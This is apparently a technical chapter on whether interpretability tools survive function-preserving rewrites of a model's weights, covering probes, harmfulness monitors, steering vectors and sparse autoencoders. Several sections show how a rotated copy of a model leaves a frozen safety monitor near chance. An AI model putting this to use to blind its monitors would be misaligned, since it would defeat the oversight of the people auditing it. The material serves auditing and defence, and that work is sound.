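The inspector first chooses a transformation that changes the numbers the tool reads. Rotating the residual stream, for example, does not test a tool that reads only neuron activations, because the rotation leaves those activations unchanged. Kim recommends proving on paper that the transformation is exact for the architecture, since an approximate one could change the model's function as well as its coordinates. If the inspected part has no exact symmetry, Kim advises reporting that and stopping.

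Kim recommends testing rescaling with three ranges of factors: 0.5 to 2, 0.25 to 4, and 0.125 to 10. Testing only the widest range invites the objection that such weights are artificial, and testing only the narrowest could hide how much the result can change.

Before using the tool, the inspector runs both versions of the model on the same inputs and compares their logits, the raw scores for each possible output. Kim records the largest logit difference and the share of inputs for which the top prediction changes. The reference code stops if the logit difference exceeds 0.01 or if more than one top prediction in a thousand changes. These defaults are loose, and Kim notes that users can tighten them. In one of the attention tests, the largest difference over 128 examples was only 1.25 × 10⁻⁵.

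If the output check fails, the test is void, because the two versions compute measurably different functions and a changed finding might correctly reflect that difference. The usual cause is probably a coding mistake, such as rotating the wrong pairs of coordinates in a model with rotary position encoding.

The result of the numerical check also depends on the inputs chosen. A one-token prompt cannot reveal any mistake in the queries and keys, because a softmax over a single score always gives 1. Agreement on some inputs does not prove agreement on all inputs, as the earlier replacement of the two-neuron network by 7·ReLU(x) showed. The proof on paper covers all inputs, and the numerical check shows whether the code follows the proof.

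Small networks allow a stronger check. Cha and colleagues studied one-hidden-layer networks that each encode an image of a handwritten digit, and calculated an upper bound on the difference between the two versions' outputs at every point of the image. The bound was 4.82 × 10⁻⁴, even after they rounded the weights to six significant digits.

### Rounding errors

Rounding matters most for the many language models that run in bfloat16, a format that keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. Suppose a residual stream vector is (256, 0.3). Rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (180.8, 181.2). Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers, so both entries become 181. Undoing the rotation then gives about (256, 0), which loses the 0.3 that bfloat16 would have stored almost exactly in the original coordinates.

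In single precision, neighboring numbers of this size are about 0.000015 apart, so the rotation adds almost no rounding error. Kim therefore runs the output check in single precision and turns off TF32, a graphics-card mode that speeds up matrix multiplication by using less precise numbers. Even then, 0.0492 percent of top predictions changed in one test on GPT-2-large, which Kim attributes to finite precision. Cha and colleagues run the original and rewritten networks through the same pipeline, because a difference in precision between the two runs could look like an effect of the rewrite.

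Some inspectors will have to work in bfloat16 because the model runs that way. They can add random noise of about the same size as the rounding error to the original model and count how often the tool's results change. Only a rate of change well above that baseline is evidence of coordinate dependence.

### Frozen, transported and refitted tools

Once the outputs match, the inspector can apply the tool to the rewritten model in three ways: frozen (unchanged), transported (converted by the known rule) or refitted (trained again). In the two-neuron example, where the rewrite multiplied neuron A's activation by 4, the frozen alarm went off on extra inputs, while the transported alarm, with its threshold at 20, matched the original. How a refitted alarm behaves depends on how the inspector sets the threshold. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of A's activations on some sample, it is also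 multiplied by 4, and the alarm goes off on the same inputs. If it is the average activation plus 1, the new threshold is equivalent to the old average plus 0.25 on the original scale, instead of plus 1, so the alarm can go off more often.

Different claims require different runs to agree with the original result.

| Claim | Run that must agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| This saved tool works on any rewritten copy of the model | Frozen | An alarm with threshold 5 catches the same inputs |
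| This neuron, head or direction has a certain property | Transported | Neuron A exceeds its threshold when x is above 2 |
| This method reaches the same finding in any coordinates | Refitted, after converting the finding by the known rule | The percentile rule gives an equivalent alarm |
| The function itself has a certain property | Refitted, with no conversion | The third word affects the prediction most |

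If the conversion rule is right, the algebra guarantees that the transported tool's results will agree. A disagreement usually means there is a mistake in the rule or the code, so this run is worth doing first. Some tools, such as a formula that scores attention heads by their gradients, have nothing to train, so their frozen and refitted runs are the same.

A tool often fails when frozen but passes when refitted. In that case, the activations still contain the information, but the saved tool can no longer extract it. If the refitted tool also fails, the method itself depends on the coordinates.

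### Counting changed answers

Even when labels exist, comparing only the tool's accuracy on the two versions can hide many changed answers. If a share r of cases goes from right to wrong, u from wrong to right, and q from one wrong answer to another, accuracy changes by u − r, but the answers differ in r + u + q of the cases. One of Cha and colleagues' weight readers changed its answer on 76 of 200 handwritten digits (38 percent), but its accuracy fell by only 10.5 percentage points. Of the changed answers, 38 went from right to wrong, 17 from wrong to right, and 21 from one wrong digit to another.

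For rankings, Kim compares the top few items in both versions and then the decision that follows from them, such as which heads to remove. The decision can stay the same when scores shift, or change even when they look stable.

Tools with random outputs need repeated runs on both versions. Suppose a tool answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability on the original model and always answers "yes" on the rewritten one. Two runs on the original disagree half the time, and so do one run on the original and one on the rewritten model. Comparing these two rates would therefore suggest that nothing changed. Repeating the run on the rewritten model reveals the change, because its answers never disagree. Cha and colleagues make the same point more generally and recommend at least two independent answers per version. A probe refitted from random starting values needs similar repetition.

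If the tool's findings do not change at all, the test also needs a positive control, a measurement that must change if the test is working. Otherwise, the inspector could miss an error, such as the software loading saved activations from the original model instead of running the rewritten one. A single raw coordinate at the reading point is a simple positive control, provided that the transformation changes it. As a second control, to check that the tool responds to the model at all, the inspector changes the function on purpose, for example by randomizing weights as Adebayo and colleagues did, and checks that the findings change.

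### What a failure shows

If the output check and the controls succeed but the finding changes, the original finding does not support a claim about the function alone. It may still be true of the original weights. Neuron A does exceed 5 when x is above 2, and an alarm based on this works as long as nobody changes the weights. A company that runs a single fixed checkpoint, and verifies the file before loading it, can keep using a tool that fails the test when frozen. The failure matters when the company moves the tool to another copy of the model, or when someone else supplies the weights.

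The argument about flat minima has a similar limit. Dinh and colleagues show that sharpness cannot by itself explain why a network does well on new data, because copies that perform equally well can be arbitrarily sharp. But training may reach only a small part of each orbit, and flatness could still predict performance within that part.

The size of the change that causes a failure also matters. Kim suggests that a tool that fails only in the widest range of factors may remain usable if its users state which coordinates they assume. If a tool fails even between 0.5 and 2, Kim recommends converting the model to a standard form first or replacing the tool, because Kim holds that ordinary checkpoints already vary this much. Kim's data do not show that much variation, since the public checkpoints described earlier needed factors much closer to 1. A failure in the 0.5 to 2 range therefore shows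 that a modest deliberate rewrite can change the tool's result, but not that ordinary variation between checkpoints would.

### What a pass leaves open

A detector that always gives the same answer passes every function-preserving test. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, behaved this way when Cha and colleagues asked it to identify shapes from a network's weights. It gave the same letter for all 60 inputs, and gave that letter even after they removed the weights from the prompt. One measure of flatness has the same defect. It is the volume of the connected region of weights around a minimum where the loss stays almost as low. Dinh and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks this volume is infinite at every minimum (setting aside networks with an all-zero weight matrix), so the measure is unaffected by rescaling but can't distinguish a good minimum from a bad one.

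A tool can also respond to the model and still give a misleading answer. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, so x matters. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat there. A method based on that gradient gives x no credit in any network that computes this function, so it passes the invariance test.

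Two attribution methods can both pass and still disagree. Suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline where both are 0. Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley-Shubik method averages over the orders in which the inputs could change and gives each input half. Both methods depend only on the function, so changing the weights while preserving the function can't show which is better. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference somewhat subjective.

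Claims about internal mechanisms need checks of another kind. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat an interpretation as a human-readable program whose steps correspond to parts of the network. One set of functions, similar to probes, translates activations into the program's symbols, and another set translates the symbols back. Their axioms require two kinds of match:

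- The translated activations should agree with the program's intermediate results.
- The network's output should rarely change when program steps replace the corresponding parts of the network.

Both requirements apply to each step on its own and to the combined steps up to that point, because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5 percent of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on half of them.

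A function-preserving test does not measure these error rates. Suppose a translation α disagrees with the program on 40 percent of inputs. After a rotation R of the residual stream, the transported translation α′(y) = α(yRᵀ) undoes the rotation and then applies α. It disagrees with the program on the same 40 percent of inputs, so the interpretation passes the test but is as inaccurate as before.

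### Similar behavior outside the orbit

The known transformations also produce only some of the networks that behave the same way. They all leave a transformer's attention patterns unchanged except for the order of the heads, so any claim based on these patterns passes automatically. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, show why such a pass is weak evidence. They studied small transformers that predict the next bracket in strings such as "[()]". A programmer would solve this task with a stack, here a running list of unmatched opening brackets. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to act like a stack by attending to the last unmatched bracket.

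Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer can solve the task without such a head. In their two-layer model, the first layer provides each bracket's type and nesting depth. The second layer's attention then has to satisfy only a balance condition. The difference between an opening bracket's score and its partner's score must be the same for every closing bracket used as the query. This lets the pair's contributions cancel, which they should because a completed pair doesn't affect what may come next. If the query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ is zero, all scores are equal and the condition holds. The head then attends equally to every token, so its attention pattern shows no trace of a stack.

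The proof that balance is enough uses a six-layer MLP after the attention step, which is more than a normal transformer layer has, so the experiments matter more. With standard training, models that reached at least 97 percent accuracy typically did not develop stack-like patterns. Wen and colleagues conclude that inspecting a single head or weight matrix can mislead, but they do not extend this criticism to work that analyzes a whole circuit. Their theory compares networks that predict optimally on valid bracket strings. These networks may differ on other inputs, so they need not be strictly function-preserving rewrites of each other.

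Separately trained models can differ both in their coordinates and in ways that no change of coordinates could produce. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, but their weights had almost nothing in common. In each model, Schiffman found a "core", a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activations. Removing the core reduced accuracy to chance, and keeping only the core preserved accuracy.

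The cores overlapped by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical, no more than two random subspaces of this size would (about 3/64, or 0.05). But when Schiffman allowed each core's coordinates to recombine linearly, the correlation between models was about 0.99, so the cores carried nearly the same information in different coordinates. This is consistent with a rotation between the models but does not prove one, because the comparison allows any linear recombination and the models only have similar accuracy.

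In a second experiment, Schiffman found differences that coordinates cannot explain. He trained three models to add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. A network can do this by representing each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding 1 becomes a fixed turn. Turns of different sizes give 26 possible versions of this method, called modes, and a network needs only one. Each model used more than one mode, and the three sets of modes differed. When training continued with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions as the models added more modes.

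Rewriting the coordinates changes neither the number of dimensions nor the size of the turns. A claim that a model uses a particular mode could therefore pass every function-preserving test and still be false of the next model trained on the same task. Schiffman recommends studying what recurs across models. This is a good way to learn how transformers solve a task in general, but it suits an audit less well, since an inspector has to judge one particular model, whose most important flaw might be absent from others.

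*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* offers a way to compare mechanisms without first identifying them. The method creates variants of each model by altering components that the task does not depend on, then checks whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If there is no such difference, the two models probably use the same algorithm, and their "congruity" score is close to 1. If a model's activations always resemble those of its own variants more, the score is 0. Two sets of activations are considered similar if a linear map can turn one into the other, so a rotated copy of a model counts as the same.

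The main test used transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Six hand-written algorithms solved the task, four by sorting and two by counting, and each had 100 variants. All 600 models were at least 96 percent accurate. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting, so models with nearly the same behavior had internal differences that no linear change of coordinates could remove. On a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name, the score between GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of open models, averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits for the task. The comparison is not fully independent of those studies because the method relied on their circuits to identify which components could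 safely be altered.

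## What happens to probes, monitors and sparse autoencoders when activations change coordinates?

A linear probe scores an activation vector by multiplying each number in it by a weight and adding up the results along with a bias. The probe's weights fit one set of coordinates. If a function-preserving transformation changes the activations but not the probe, the probe applies its weights to the wrong numbers. Monitors, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders have the same problem because they also store vectors that fit one set of coordinates.

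### A probe after a quarter turn

For example, a probe might have weights w = (1, 0) and bias −0.5 and flag an input as harmful when the score is positive. For the activation (2, 1), the score is 2·1 + 1·0 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe flags the input.

Now suppose someone rotates the residual stream by a quarter turn and adjusts the surrounding matrices so that the model's output stays the same. Every activation (a, b) becomes (−b, a), so (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). The frozen probe gives −1·1 + 2·0 − 0.5 = −1.5 and no longer flags the input. To transport the probe, we rotate its weights the same way, which gives w′ = (0, 1). The score is then −1·0 + 2·1 − 0.5 = 1.5, as before. The bias and the alarm threshold don't need to change.

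The general rule covers any invertible matrix A. If the activation x becomes xA, the transported weights are w(A⁻¹)ᵀ, because

(xA)(w(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = xAA⁻¹wᵀ = xwᵀ

For a rotation R, (R⁻¹)ᵀ equals R, so the weights turn together with the activations.

On the rotated model, the frozen probe's score is xRwᵀ plus the bias, which is the score a probe with weights wRᵀ would give on the original model. In the example those weights are (0, −1), so the frozen probe responds only to the second coordinate, with the sign reversed.

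### Random rotations in thousands of dimensions

A quarter turn in two dimensions moves the probe's direction by exactly 90 degrees, and a random rotation in a large model usually moves it by close to 90 degrees. Suppose the probe's direction w has length 1 and R is a rotation chosen uniformly at random. Then wRᵀ is equally likely to point anywhere, and its cosine with w is one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the frozen direction is usually within about one degree of perpendicular to the correct one.

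This removes almost all of a monitor's signal. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average, harmful prompts score 4, both groups have a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor flags scores above 3. It catches 84 percent of harmful prompts and falsely flags 0.13 percent of harmless ones. Now suppose the activations vary equally in all directions, the two groups differ only along w, and the frozen monitor's direction has a cosine of 0.016 with the correct one. Harmful prompts then score only 0.06 on average, and the monitor flags about 0.17 percent of them. The AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, falls from 0.998 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. If the cosine is negative, the AUC falls slightly below 0.5.

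Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction could keep either more or less of the signal than this. The average activation is also rarely zero, and rotating it shifts all the scores together, so a frozen monitor could flag almost every prompt or none.

Ordinary updates turn the relevant directions much less. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one distilled from a stronger reasoning model and one tuned to follow instructions. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the main test set changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. Even a 35-degree turn leaves a cosine of 0.82 between the old and new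 directions. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, slightly more than the cosines alone would predict.

Fine-tuning moves gradually away from the base model's coordinates, while an exact rewrite can apply any rotation in one step. A probe that keeps working after fine-tuning could therefore fail on a rotated copy of the model it was trained on.

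### Which training recipes find the same probe again?

An inspector with labeled examples can train a new probe on the rotated model. Whether it matches the transported probe depends on the recipe.

First, the family of candidate probes must include the transported probe. Linear probes with a bias meet this condition for every invertible change of coordinates, because a linear function of the new activations is also a linear function of the old ones. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that any family of probes, including nonlinear ones, should have this property if it is meant to reveal structure already in the activations. Decision trees that test one coordinate at a time lack it, because after a rotation a single test would usually have to combine many coordinates.

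Linear probes are usually trained with logistic regression, which looks for weights that fit the labels well, often with a penalty on large weights. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves that with an L2 penalty, which is on the sum of squared weights, any rotation of the inputs, here the activations, rotates the learned weights in the same way. The rotated weights give the same predictions on the rotated inputs and have the same sum of squares, so if the original weights were the best before the rotation, the rotated weights are the best after it.

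Without a penalty, the fit depends only on the scores, so by the same argument the refitted probe would match the original after any invertible change. Ng adds that this requires a single best solution, which probes on language models rarely have. Tsatsos, for example, had 450 training prompts and activations with at least 3,584 numbers, and with so few examples, many weight vectors usually fit the labels perfectly.

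The L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of absolute weights, depends on the choice of axes. The weights (1, 0) have an absolute sum of 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41, so the penalty on the same probe rises by 41 percent. A 90-degree rotation would leave the penalty unchanged, because it only swaps coordinates and flips signs. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation typically multiplies the penalty on a probe that uses a single coordinate by about 51.

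L1 is popular because it finds properties encoded in only a few coordinates. Ng proves that the number of training examples L1 needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant coordinates, while for any rotationally invariant method it grows at least linearly in the worst case. In Ng's simulations with 100 examples and one relevant coordinate, the error rate with L1 stayed very low with up to 1,000 coordinates, while the error rate with L2 rose toward 50 percent. An L1 probe could therefore work well on the original model but poorly after refitting on a rotated copy, because the information is still in the activations but no longer in a few coordinates.

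Many recipes also rescale each coordinate to the same spread before training, as Tsatsos does. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Rescaling gives both a standard deviation of 1. If we first rotate the activations by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes the old ones and has a standard deviation of about 7.1. Rescaling then divides both by 7.1, so the direction that had a standard deviation of 1 ends up with 0.14. A probe needs weights about seven times as large to use that direction to the same extent, which makes the L2 penalty on them about 50 times as high. The refitted probe will therefore tend to rely on that direction less, although the rescaling would make no difference without a penalty.

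Refitting a probe with an L2 penalty gives an equivalent probe only if the change of coordinates is a rotation. If a transformation doubles one coordinate of a value vector in an attention head, a probe can get the same effect from that coordinate with half the weight, which cuts the penalty on that weight to a quarter. The refitted probe will then rely more on the doubled coordinate.

Finally, the optimizer can matter. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and this direction rotates with the coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) gives a short proof of this and points out that Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, behaves differently because it adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. Adam's first step keeps little more than the signs of the gradient, so a gradient of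 (3, 1) produces a step along (1, 1). Rotating that gradient by an eighth of a turn gives (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again steps along (1, 1). In the old coordinates that step points along (1, 0), so the original and rotated runs move in different directions from the start.

The choice of optimizer doesn't affect a penalized logistic regression trained to the end, because there is only one best solution. It matters for probes with hidden layers and for training that stops early. Ng lists multilayer networks as rotationally invariant if their random starting weights favor no direction, but that holds for ordinary gradient descent. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) explains that rotating a network's inputs amounts to rotating its weights, so Adam's results can change when the data rotate. This applies to probes, since their inputs are a model's activations.

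*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compares copies of a transformer that started training with the same function but with rotated coordinates inside their attention heads. Gradient descent kept the copies functionally alike, but Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56 percent of their size. That figure doesn't carry over to probes, which are much simpler than transformers, but an inspector can avoid this dependence on coordinates by training probes with gradient descent or a solver that reaches the single best solution.

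### Mean differences and steering vectors

Some tools require no training. A difference-in-means vector, for example, is the average activation on one set of prompts, such as harmful ones, minus the average on another. If every activation x becomes xA, where A is any invertible matrix, both averages are multiplied by A, so recomputing the vector v gives vA, up to rounding. A constant added to all activations cancels in the subtraction.

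Researchers often use such a vector for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs to change its behavior. The transported vector has the same effect as before, because (x + v)A = xA + vA, but a frozen vector pushes the activations in a different direction. In the two-dimensional example, adding 3·(1, 0) to the activation (2, 1) gives (5, 1) and raises the probe's score from 1.5 to 4.5. In the rotated model, the same activation is (−1, 2), and adding the same vector gives (2, 2), which is (2, −2) in the old coordinates. Only the second coordinate has changed, so the correctly transported probe still gives 1.5.

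A frozen steering vector can therefore do more damage than a frozen probe, because it changes the model's behavior in an unintended way rather than only giving a wrong reading. Auditors who try to suppress a model's refusals by steering, and see no effect, could wrongly conclude that the refusals do not depend on the direction the vector was supposed to represent.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each activation x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a list of codes, z = ReLU(xW_enc + b_enc), most of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = zD + b_dec, where each row of D is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty that keeps most codes at zero.

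To transport an autoencoder when x becomes xA, we replace W_enc with A⁻¹W_enc, D with DA, and b_dec with b_dec A. The codes don't change, so a feature that fired on legal text still does. The reconstruction error x − x̂ becomes (x − x̂)A, which has the same length as before if A is a rotation but generally not if A is a stretch.

A frozen autoencoder fails in both its encoder and its decoder. For example, a dictionary might have one feature with encoder weights (1, 0), encoder bias −0.5, decoder direction (1, 0) and no decoder bias. For the activation (2, 1), the code is 1.5 and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. The quarter turn moves the activation to (−1, 2), so the encoder computes −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The feature no longer fires, the reconstruction is (0, 0), and the squared error rises to 5.

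Refitting an autoencoder is less predictable. Under a rotation, every autoencoder for the original model has a counterpart for the rotated one with the same reconstruction error and the same codes, so the two training problems have equally good solutions. But each problem has many good solutions, and which one Adam reaches depends on the coordinates as well as the random starting weights. The inspector therefore needs repeated runs on both versions, as with other tools that give random results.

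An autoencoder's codes can also change while the model's weights stay fixed. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows that in a linear autoencoder without a sparsity penalty, rotating the codes and adjusting the decoder to match leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A probe that reads all the codes can be adjusted for the rotation, but a probe restricted to a few codes cannot in general. For example, if a single code of 1 carries the signal, a 45-degree rotation spreads it over two codes of 0.71 each. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the right individual features. A sparsity penalty rules out most of these rotations, because spreading a signal over more codes increases the penalty, but some ambiguity generally remains.

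### What a claim about a representation has to specify

Interpretability research often relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this is a family of different claims, because researchers rarely say which changes of coordinates should leave the claim true. They ask for four things:

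- a group G, meaning a set of coordinate changes that researchers can combine and reverse, after which the representation counts as the same
- an object, such as a displacement, a probe or a subspace, together with the rule by which G changes it
- a procedure F that computes the object from a representation φ
- a predicate P, which is what the researcher finally asserts about the object

For example, a claim might be that harmful and harmless prompts have different average activations at a layer. The object is the difference between the two averages, the procedure is to compute it, and the predicate is that it isn't zero. G can contain every invertible matrix, because none of them turns a non-zero vector into zero. If the predicate were that the difference is longer than 5, G could contain rotations but not changes of scale.

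The procedure must be equivariant and the predicate invariant. For every g in G and every object m, this means

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m)

from which it follows that P(F(g·φ)) = P(g·F(φ)) = P(F(φ)), so the claim has the same truth value in all the permitted coordinates. A further condition comes from the architecture. G must include every coordinate change that a function-preserving transformation can produce at the chosen reading point. Otherwise the claim would not be about the function alone.

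Researchers can satisfy the equations trivially by choosing a very small group G, so Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it holds.

### Why a probe and a steering vector change differently

Programs store probe weights and steering vectors in the same format, as a list of d numbers, and many studies use one in place of the other. This causes no problem under a rotation, which transforms both in the same way, but other changes transform them differently. Suppose A doubles the first coordinate. A steering vector (1, 1) is a difference between activations, so it becomes (2, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) needs weights (0.5, 1) to give the same output as before. The cosine between the two falls from 1 to 0.8.

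Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probe weights into non-zero steering vectors can give consistent results under all invertible changes of coordinates. The conversion needs a fixed definition of length and angle. Given that definition, it is consistent under rotations and, if only the steering vector's direction matters, under uniform rescaling too.

If all activations grow by a factor of 10, steering vectors must grow by the same factor to have the same effect, while probe weights must shrink by that factor to give the same output. Someone who steers by adding the probe weights to the activations then steers 100 times too weakly. Inference-time intervention, a steering method for more truthful answers, avoids this by normalizing the probe's direction and multiplying it by the standard deviation of the activations along it. Yao and colleagues show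 that the resulting steering vector scales and rotates with the activations.

Yao and colleagues also criticize a well-known study of refusals by Arditi and colleagues, which used one difference-in-means vector in two ways. It added the vector at full length to make a model refuse, and removed the vector's direction from the activations to stop refusals. Yao and colleagues treat the displacement and the direction as different objects, and think the conclusion that there is a single refusal direction is stronger than either experiment supports. This criticism matters little for exact rewrites of the residual stream, because a rotation turns the displacement and the direction together, and both experiments would give the same results on every rotated copy.

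### Which measurements survive which changes

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the largest group of coordinate changes that leaves them unchanged. In the table below, a measurement unaffected by the changes in one of the first three rows is also unaffected by those in any row between that row and the last.

| Changes of coordinates | Measurements that survive |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a constant shift | Exact rank and span of the centered activations; whether one subspace contains another; dimension of the overlap of two subspaces; canonical correlations between two sets of activations |
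| Rotations, reflections and one overall scale, plus a shift | Cosines and angles between directions; angles between subspaces; leading principal subspace; effective rank; intrinsic dimension; linear CKA, a similarity score for two sets of activations; agreement between nearest neighbors |
| Rotations and reflections, plus a shift | Lengths and distances; steering strength; rank counted with an absolute cutoff; Procrustes distance, the mismatch left after the best rotation; an autoencoder's reconstruction error |
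| Reordering and sign flips of an autoencoder's codes | The sparsity penalty |

An analysis with several stages is usually unaffected by a change of coordinates only if every stage is. Canonical correlation analysis, for example, gives the same result after any invertible linear change. A common variant called SVCCA first discards the directions in which the activations vary least. Stretching the activations can change which directions those are, so SVCCA can give a different result, and the later correlation step can't correct for this.

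The table does not show which changes an inspector has to expect. That depends on the reading point, and the transformations from the earlier sections give the answer:

| Reading point | Known function-preserving changes | Do cosines between directions survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, with RMSNorm | Rotations, reflections, one overall scale | Yes |
| Output of a norm | The same rotations, and a separate factor for each coordinate through the gains | No |
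| Queries and keys without rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | A rotation and a separate scale in each plane | No |
| Values | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Neuron activations with GELU | Reordering | Yes |
| Neuron activations with SwiGLU | Reordering, and a separate factor for each neuron | No |

The cosine between two probe directions on the residual stream is the same in every known function-preserving rewrite of the model, but it can change if the probes read activations one step later, after the norm has multiplied each coordinate by its gain. Readers therefore need to know exactly where the activations were read to interpret a reported cosine.

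### Why cosines between keys aren't properties of the function

Keys show the problem most clearly, because they can change as long as queries change in the opposite way. Consider an attention head with rotary encoding and two planes, and the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), which have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first plane of every key by 10 and divide the first plane of every query by 10, all attention scores stay the same. But the keys become (10, 0, 1, 0) and (10, 0, −1, 0), which look almost identical, with a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. If we instead divide the first plane of every key by 10 and multiply the first plane of every query by 10, the scores again stay the same, but the keys look almost opposite, with a cosine of about −0.98.

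Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting the stored keys and values of some earlier tokens. KeyDiff uses the cosines between keys to choose which tokens to drop. It could therefore drop different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function, and the two could then give different answers. Yao and colleagues object to explaining KeyDiff's success by the geometry of the keys, because that geometry can change while the computation stays the same. They don't dispute that KeyDiff performs well on the models its developers tested.

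They propose a distance that doesn't have this defect. For two keys k₁ and k₂, it is the square root of

mean over queries q of (q·(k₁ − k₂))²

This distance measures how much the attention scores would change if one key replaced the other. When the keys' first plane grows by a factor of 10, the queries' first plane shrinks by the same factor, so their products stay the same. If the queries vary equally in all directions, this distance is proportional to the ordinary distance. If the keys also have equal lengths, KeyDiff's rule works as a special case.

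### Does it matter what other weights would show?

One could object that the cosines between a model's keys are facts about the weights that training produced and a company runs, whatever their values in a rewritten copy. Yao and colleagues agree that such a cosine is a property of those weights and of the procedure that produced them, but they say a researcher who wants to claim more has to show that it stays stable across random seeds and training runs.

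The objection matters for an audit because a tool that depends on coordinates can still work on one fixed file. The reply's test, stability across seeds, also doesn't quite fit an audit. Training runs with different seeds could produce similar cosines because the same optimizer and weight decay favor the same kind of coordinates. A rewrite after training could still change the cosine without changing the function. Stability across seeds therefore supports predictions only about models that come unaltered from the same training process.

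Another objection is that the proposal only renames assumptions that researchers already make. Park and colleagues, for example, openly choose a notion of angle under which unrelated concepts are perpendicular. Yao and colleagues respond that stating the assumption makes a disagreement easier to settle. Critics of Park and colleagues' work have argued that near-perpendicular directions are common in high dimensions anyway, and both sides can now argue about whether this notion of angle is justified.

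### Evidence from experiments

No published experiment appears to have run a probe, an autoencoder or a language model trained to read activations on an exactly rotated language model, or on one compressed with a rotation method such as QuaRot or SpinQuant. The closest is Karasan's study of evidence checking, in which changed coordinates altered many decisions. The results above for frozen and transported tools therefore rest on algebra, which is a firm basis for the scores, apart from rounding. The algebra does not show how much signal a random direction keeps in real activations, or how much a refitted L1 probe or autoencoder would change.

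Experiments on ordinary compression don't fill this gap. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties, including harmfulness and personal data, on two language models and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Quantization did little harm. In 840 combinations of probe, layer and quantized model, no probe's AUC fell below 0.70, and only 1.9 percent lost 0.05 or more. After fine-tuning with small adapters, 43 to 54 percent lost at least that much. But none of the quantization methods in the study rotates the residual stream, so a company that relied on this result could break its monitor by switching to a method that does.

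Duan's repair method is more directly relevant to this question. It runs both versions of the model on the same unlabeled prompts, fits a matrix that maps the new activations to the old ones, and then applies the frozen probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. As a control, Duan replaced the fitted matrix with a random orthogonal one, which has much the same effect as applying a frozen probe to a randomly rotated model. The results were much worse than with no repair, as expected from the algebra, though Duan gives no figures for them.

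Rounding can damage autoencoder features even without a rotation. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, to 7 bits and then applied a frozen autoencoder to the model. The model's prediction error on text fell slightly, yet 18.7 percent of the active features degraded. A test on a rotation-quantized model would therefore have to transport the autoencoder into the rotated coordinates first, so that any remaining change would come from the rounding.

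It would also need a baseline for how much refitting changes the results on the original model. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) measured one for steering methods in a study of quantized models. Refitting on the 8-bit model changed the average push by 2 to 3 percent, no more than refitting on the original model with new random seeds or different data. At 4 bits the change was two to four times as large as this noise. Even so, one steering method removed 88 to 92 percent of the toxic output whether or not it was refitted.

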